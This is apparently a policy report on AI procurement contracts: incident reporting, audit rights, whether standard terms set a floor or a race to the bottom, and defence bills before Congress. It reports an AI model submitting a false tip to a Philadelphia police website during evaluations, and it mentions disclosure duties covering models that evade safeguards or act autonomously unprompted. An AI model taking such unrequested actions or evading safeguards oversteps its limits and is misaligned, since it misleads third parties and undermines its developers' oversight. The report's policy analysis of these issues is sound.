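Parts of the cybersecurity clause would transfer easily to AI contracts. The contractor has to report an incident even if it hasn't broken the contract, and the Pentagon's rules add that a report is not by itself evidence of inadequate security, so a supplier can give notice without admitting fault. An AI term could likewise require a report whenever an agent makes more than, say, ten wrong decisions with the same cause. In the benefits case, the supplier would have had to report on day three, without any argument over whether the system conformed to the contract.

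The duty to preserve evidence would transfer too, but it would have to cover more. Investigators need copies of the affected machines after a cyberattack, and after a bad model update they also need the old model, so that they can run the 400 claims through both versions and see what changed. If the developer has already withdrawn the old version, investigators may be able to tell from a log what the agent did, but not what the old version would have decided. A contract should therefore require access to the earlier version for some months after each update.

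Certification would be much harder to transfer to AI. An assessor can usually establish whether a company requires a second login check or keeps its software patched, and the same list of 110 requirements works for a shipyard and a software firm. AI has no equivalent list that buyers and suppliers accept. The best-known certificate, based on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a company could hold it and still sell an agent that closes the wrong claims.

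An error rate that is acceptable in a system that sorts post may be unacceptable in one that can stop someone's income. A vague promise about accuracy is harder to enforce under the False Claims Act than a specific one. MORSECORP's two scores could be compared on a published scale, where they were 246 points apart. But a company that promised only "reasonable efforts" at accuracy could be careless for years without stating anything a whistleblower could prove false.

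This is a good reason to test the particular system on the buyer's own cases. Before accepting the update, the benefits office could have run the new model on 500 old claims with known correct answers. If those claims resembled the current ones, the model would have wrongly closed about 20 of them, enough to stop the release. GSA's clause already lets the government run such tests.

The office could also check a few decisions every day. If a caseworker had reviewed a random sample of 50 of the agent's 1,000 decisions on the first day, the chance of finding at least one wrong closure would have been about 87%. Daily checks are faster than any of the notice periods and don't depend on the supplier's honesty, but they take staff time, which the office may have bought the agent to save.

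### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed a group of such incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

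The police do not appear to have had a contract that covered the model's actions. According to the title of Anthropic's report, the model took these actions during the company's own evaluations and internal work, so it wasn't performing a service for the city. Even if another Philadelphia office had been paying for Claude, that contract would not normally have covered a test at Anthropic.

All the reporting terms in the benefits case require a supplier to report to its customer. The police were not a customer, so stricter wording would not have helped them. The Australian clauses, for example, require the supplier to notify the buyer immediately, but here there was no buyer to notify.

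A 72-hour limit would also have dealt with only part of the complaint. The police objected to slow detection as well as slow reporting, and the 72 hours usually start only when the supplier discovers a problem. A developer that seldom reviews its agents' actions could take two months to find a false tip, report it the next day and still meet the deadline. A faster warning would require the developer to have a duty to monitor what its agents do on other people's websites, and that duty would have to be owed to someone.

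Data-breach laws in every US state already require companies to notify residents when certain personal information is exposed, even if those residents are not customers. A similar law for AI agents could require a developer to tell a website's owner when the developer's agent has submitted false information there. It could also cover the 400 benefit claimants, who have no contract with the supplier either.

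### Have governments used these rights?

It is unclear whether any government has yet used an audit right written specifically for AI, or penalised a supplier for breaching an AI clause. GSA's final clause has been in force only since 19 October. Little is known about how many contracts contain the EU or Australian clauses, let alone what happened under them. Buyers may also settle failed tests privately. The Pentagon did penalise Anthropic, but for refusing a term rather than breaching one.

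In Australia, Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained AI-generated errors. A university researcher, Christopher Rudge, found the false references after the department had published the report. No audit had exposed the errors, and the department had accepted the work without noticing them, so an audit right would have helped only if someone had thought to use it.

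In June 2024, New York City's comptroller published an audit of the police department's contract for ShotSpotter, which uses microphones and software, including machine learning, to detect gunfire. Police had responded to 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 122 of them, or 13%, as shootings. The false alarms did not breach the contract, because its performance target counted only the shootings that the system missed. The company met that target in almost every borough. The comptroller's power to investigate came from the city charter and didn't depend on an audit term in the contract.

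The best-known American penalty for a failed benefits system predates any AI clause. In 2006 Indiana hired IBM to modernise its welfare system under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract. The new system replaced much of the caseworkers' role with call centres and electronic files. After complaints about delays and wrongly refused claims, the state cancelled the contract in 2009, and both sides sued. The first trial judge ruled for IBM, but in 2016 the state's supreme court held that the company had materially breached the contract, and in 2017 another judge awarded Indiana a net $78 million.

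## Whether standard terms set a floor or start a race to the bottom

Few AI suppliers have had to pay for breaking a contract term that protects the public. Standard terms could still help if suppliers changed their products to meet them before anything went wrong. Supporters hope the terms will set a floor of protection that no supplier or buyer can bargain below. Critics expect a race to the bottom, in which each supplier gives up limits because its rivals will.

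### The argument for a floor

The argument that standard terms set a floor has three premises: governments are big enough customers to influence suppliers, a single text makes compliance cheaper, and suppliers then apply the same terms to all their customers.

Governments' direct spending on the leading models still looks modest. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four developers were worth up to $200 million each, and civilian agencies can get Grok for $0.42. A company that charges so little presumably wants something else, such as later sales or the prestige of a government customer. Large governments, though not town councils, therefore have more influence than their spending alone would give them.

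The buyer also has to know what to ask for. Sanchez-Graells calls a public body a "rule-taker" if it lets others fill in its template, and being large does not help a buyer in that position.

Standard terms save suppliers work only if buyers use the same text. An AI company selling to American agencies may have to read GSA's clause, the Department of Energy's clause and a Pentagon template that each military service can adapt. The EU clauses save suppliers more work because they take most of their duties from the AI Act, so a supplier that has prepared for the Act has already done much of what they require. But Sanchez-Graells calls this copying a "conveyor belt" that carries the Act's shortcomings into contracts.

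Research on other kinds of procurement suggests that government terms can spread beyond government contracts. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a green building standard. They reported in 2014 that the rules also led private developers to adopt the standard and local suppliers to invest in green building skills. Conrad Miller studied American employers that had to take steps to recruit black workers because they held federal contracts. He reported in 2017 that the rules raised the black share of their workforce by an average of 0.8 percentage points after five years, and that the share kept growing at a similar pace after the employers no longer held federal contracts.

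In both cases, the government's rule made companies learn something they could then use elsewhere. Many AI terms might work the same way. A developer that has built a logging system or a 72-hour reporting procedure for a government has little reason to scrap it when selling to a bank.

A limit on use is much easier to vary between customers. Anthropic supplied the military with a separate version of its model, Claude Gov, and the disputed draft of OpenAI's Pentagon contract described special models with "minimal refusal rates". There seems to be no study of whether AI suppliers have extended government terms to private customers. The premise that they do is plausible for testing and record-keeping but doubtful for limits on surveillance or weapons.

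### The argument for a race

The race argument also has three premises: the buyer wants fewer limits, it can replace a supplier that refuses, and one supplier's acceptance weakens the others' position.

The Pentagon has wanted fewer limits since Hegseth's order of January 2026. Tillipman points out that once a buyer insists on "any lawful use", suppliers have to justify and negotiate every form of oversight. The European and Australian buyers instead wanted more testing and better records from suppliers. The two arguments are therefore partly about different terms. A buyer gains when suppliers compete to offer more testing, and it may also gain when they compete to place fewer limits on how it uses the AI.

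Replacing a supplier is possible but can take a long time. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find targets, after thousands of its employees protested. But Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir quickly took over the work. The platform that grew out of the project has since supported strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Google's withdrawal changed who did the work but had little visible effect on whether the military received it.

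Anthropic has been harder to replace. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude, although the military was relying more on OpenAI. In March, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A supplier in that position has some bargaining power but may have no practical way to leave.

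OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to his staff how one company's acceptance of the government's terms affects the others. He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

### An illustrative game with two suppliers

A simple game with invented numbers shows how this pressure works. Two suppliers compete for a contract worth 200, and the buyer demands a term that removes the suppliers' limits. A supplier that accepts the term loses 60 in reputation. If both refuse, the buyer drops the term and the suppliers split the contract. The table gives one supplier's result, and its rival faces the same choice.

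| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier refuses** | 100 | 0 |
| **Supplier accepts** | 140 | 40 |

If the rival refuses, a supplier gets 140 by accepting (the whole contract less 60) and 100 by refusing. If the rival accepts, the supplier gets 40 by accepting (half the contract less 60) and nothing by refusing. Each supplier therefore does better by accepting, whatever the other does. Each ends up with 40, although each would have had 100 if both had refused.

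Several changes could alter the result:

| Change | What the suppliers do | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| A statute bans the disputed uses | Both sign and get 100 each | The wording, without the banned uses |
| A lone refuser gains 50 in reputation | One accepts and gets 140; the other refuses and gets 50 | Unrestricted use of one supplier's system |
| The same gain, but the buyer's retaliation costs the refuser 30 | Both accept and get 40 each | Unrestricted use of both |
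| Accepting costs 110 in reputation, not 60 | Both refuse and get 100 each | Neither system without limits |

The statute works because it stops the suppliers from competing by dropping their limits on use. "Any lawful use" no longer includes the banned uses, so neither supplier damages its reputation by signing, and neither can win the contract by permitting more. This assumes that the statute covers the same uses as the suppliers' limits and that somebody enforces it.

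A statute that covers only some of those uses might make accepting more tempting. Suppose it halves the reputational damage from signing, to 30. A supplier that accepts alone now gets 170, and if both accept, each gets 70. Both still give up their remaining limits.

A reputational gain from refusing would probably not make both suppliers refuse. If the gain is above 40, a supplier does better by refusing when its rival has accepted. But if the rival refuses, the supplier still gets 140 by accepting and only 100 by refusing. The likely outcome is that one supplier refuses and the other accepts, so the buyer still gets a system without the limits. To make both refuse, the cost of accepting would have to exceed 100.

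The suppliers could also refuse together, but an agreement between competitors about contract terms may break antitrust law. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reports an attempt to relax those rules for AI, but it is unclear whether the exemption would have covered a joint refusal.

### What the suppliers actually did

AI companies never jointly refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, and by May eight companies had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks.

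Anthropic's refusal helped its reputation. According to Tillipman, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting the company's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to first place in Apple's App Store. Support for such limits may be wider still. In a poll by the advocacy group ARI, 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. But ARI campaigns for these limits, and people who support them in a poll may not switch chatbots because of them.

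Before Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures, the government's retaliation also threatened to cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the term. Anthropic's leaders may have been unwilling to supply Claude for those uses, a motive that a game about money and reputation leaves out.

OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. A supplier that has accepted a term has good commercial reasons to want this, because uniform terms stop a less cautious rival from undercutting it and make it harder for a stricter one to advertise the difference. Uniform terms would also set a floor, but only at the level of OpenAI's own terms, which allow all lawful purposes. The department does not seem to have offered every company the same text, since Google's reported wording differs.

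OpenAI strengthened the contract's wording on surveillance in response to public criticism, which reduced the damage to its reputation. Altman conceded that the original deal had been "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The revision did not change who decides what the contract means.

The General Services Administration (GSA) dropped the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals from its March draft after trade associations objected on behalf of many suppliers at once. This looks more like the outcome in which both suppliers refuse. GSA had published the draft for comment, and American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together. The Pentagon, by contrast, negotiated with each company separately and mostly in private.

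Suppliers used the same process to weaken duties that might have helped the public, such as the duty to report every known breach of the clause. Suppliers that act together can protect the limits they set on the government, but they will also resist duties that give them extra work.

### Better for the buyer, worse for the public

A single clause can act as a floor and a race to the bottom at once. Suppose an agency wants a language model to read 50,000 people's social media posts and predict who will join a protest. The use is lawful, but the developer's usage policy forbids it. GSA's March draft would have affected the agency and those people differently:

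| Term | The agency | The people whose posts it reads |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier may not train other customers' models on government data | Keeps its work confidential | Their posts stay out of other products |
| The government may test the model | Can find errors | They benefit only if the agency acts on the results |
| The clause overrides the supplier's policies | Can run the project | They lose the developer's ban on it |

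The agency would have gained from every term. The 50,000 people would have gained some privacy from other companies but none from the agency, and they would have lost the one rule that could have stopped the project. On that point, the developer's ordinary terms would have protected them better.

Less aggressive wording can have a similar effect. The British order for medical AI excludes all other supplier terms, and the Australian template cancels licences that staff accept with a click. Buyers have good reasons to exclude such licences, which can contain charges and liabilities that nobody has negotiated. But the usage policy often comes with the same licence, and these clauses remove it too unless someone writes it into the contract.

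A drafter could keep the buyer's protection and avoid this side effect by canceling the supplier's terms except for its limits on a short list of uses, such as tracking individuals or predicting crimes. The Pentagon would object that a company should not decide what the military may do, but a benefits office has much less reason to object because it seldom needs AI for those purposes.

### Can contracts replace public law?

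Tillipman argues that contracts cannot substitute for public law. Legislators debate a statute in public, it binds everyone it covers, and it lasts until they change it. Two parties can negotiate a contract in secret and rewrite it the next week. OpenAI announced important changes to its surveillance terms by posting an internal memo on social media.

She also doubts that a supplier can police the government through a contract. A supplier may have the right to leave, but by the time it leaves, the use it objected to has already happened. Meanwhile, the administration is removing procurement rules that no statute requires, so more depends on what each supplier negotiates.

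The hiring rules that Miller studied show how fragile such protection can be. They came from an executive order that President Johnson signed in 1965 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, a statute that bans employment discrimination, stayed in force. The general terms of the Biden administration's AI procurement memo lasted eleven days.

The reply is that contracts move faster than legislatures. OpenAI obtained its new surveillance wording within three days, and GSA took about seven months to turn its first draft into a binding clause. Congress can be far slower. The 2026 defence authorisation act, passed in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to create a common method for assessing its AI models, but the method is not due until June 2027 and the assessments of major systems not until January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). Developers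 will have released many new models by then. Detailed statutes can also go out of date, and the same paper suggests that Congress could make strict rules on autonomous weapons expire after a year or two so that it has to review them.

Contract terms can be revised quickly, which is useful for matters that change with the technology, such as test methods and notice periods. But rules on whether the government may track its citizens without a warrant do not need to change with every new model. An administration can also remove a contractual limit as fast as it added one.

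Congress can combine the two by ordering an agency to write contract terms. Section 1513 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI and apply them to its contractors by amending its procurement rules or by similar action. The legal site Lawfare notes that the standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts. The Pentagon can update the details, but it can't drop the duty without Congress. It still has a lot of discretion, because it must weigh the security benefits against how much the standards would slow AI down, and Hegseth has said that speed matters more.

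### What Congress has passed

The 2026 act mostly requires the Pentagon to plan, assess and report. If the department waives its directive on autonomous weapons, it must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days and give its reasons. Under an earlier act it must also brief them within 30 days of changing the directive, which would cover the update that President Trump ordered in June. These duties let Congress find out what the department has done, but they don't forbid any use of AI or protect a supplier that insists on a limit.

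The assessments also have a large gap because they cover only "major" AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year in the department. Systems used only for research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A targeting tool for a 60-person unit could fall outside the definition.

Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* finds another omission. The act appears to stop companies from owning a missile defence system and renting it to the Pentagon, but it has no such rule for surveillance and targeting tools such as Maven, which Palantir owns and licenses to the military.

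### What Congress is considering

The next annual defence bill, for 2027, could set firmer limits. Several senators have also proposed separate bills, but none appears to have passed.

| Proposal | Main AI provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 defence bill, House version | New policy on autonomous weapons within a year, identifying the commanders responsible | The House passed it by 216 to 212 on 22 July |
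| 2027 defence bill, Senate committee version | Human supervision and a way to stop autonomous weapons; a record of failures and near misses; no AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | The committee approved it by 18 to 9 in June; the Senate has not passed it |
| AI Guardrails Act | Bans on three uses, including domestic mass surveillance and nuclear launch | Proposed in March |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Bans on nuclear launch by AI, domestic surveillance of Americans and most fully autonomous weapons | Introduced in June |
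| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Reporting duties for large AI contractors | Proposed in October |

The two bills with explicit bans come closest to the statute in the game. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that some military decisions must stay with people however good the AI becomes. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill goes further on surveillance. It would ban AI surveillance of Americans, without the qualifier "mass", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. If either ban became law, a supplier that had signed an "any lawful use" term could no longer offer the Pentagon the banned use.

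The Senate committee's version of the defence bill would set a floor mainly for weapons. Liang finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills, so suppliers could still be pressured to drop their own limits on it. The bill also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not make clear whether the Pentagon could still waive its review of new weapons. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), calls the provision a step forward but warns that without ways to hold people accountable it may preserve only "the appearance of human control".

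*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House committee's text would require guidelines for AI that supports or "materially" influences decisions to use force. This would cover software that recommends targets for people to approve, which the current directive on autonomous weapons largely misses. The Pentagon would write the guidelines, so suppliers can't yet know what they would forbid. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the House bill would also limit which contract clauses apply to commercial products. That could make it harder to add protective AI clauses to ordinary purchases.

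The October bill, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and Gillibrand, uses the Pentagon's buying power while Congress has no general AI law. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that they would have to:

- disclose who has access to their model weights, and any past evasion of safeguards or unprompted autonomous actions by their models;
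- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that they are material;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

These duties would fill some gaps in OpenAI's published terms, which don't require incident reporting. No large supplier could win a contract by offering to report less than its rivals. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, and the bill as Vincent describes it doesn't limit what the Pentagon may do with AI. It would set a floor for the buyer's security but give little direct protection to anyone under surveillance. In the House, Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a related measure that relied on voluntary guidance.

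All these provisions probably depend on the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House version includes an unrelated measure on voter eligibility, and in July a Senate vote to begin debate on its own version failed with 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). By September, the watchdog group POGO expected the two chambers to start negotiating a joint text, perhaps from the Senate committee's draft.

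The bill was still before Congress on 17 November, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged members to pass it without restrictions that he thought would harm the AI chip industry. Congress has on average completed these bills in mid-November, so this was not unusually late. Negotiators can still remove the AI provisions. In 2025, shortly before the final vote, they dropped a proposal to override state AI laws.
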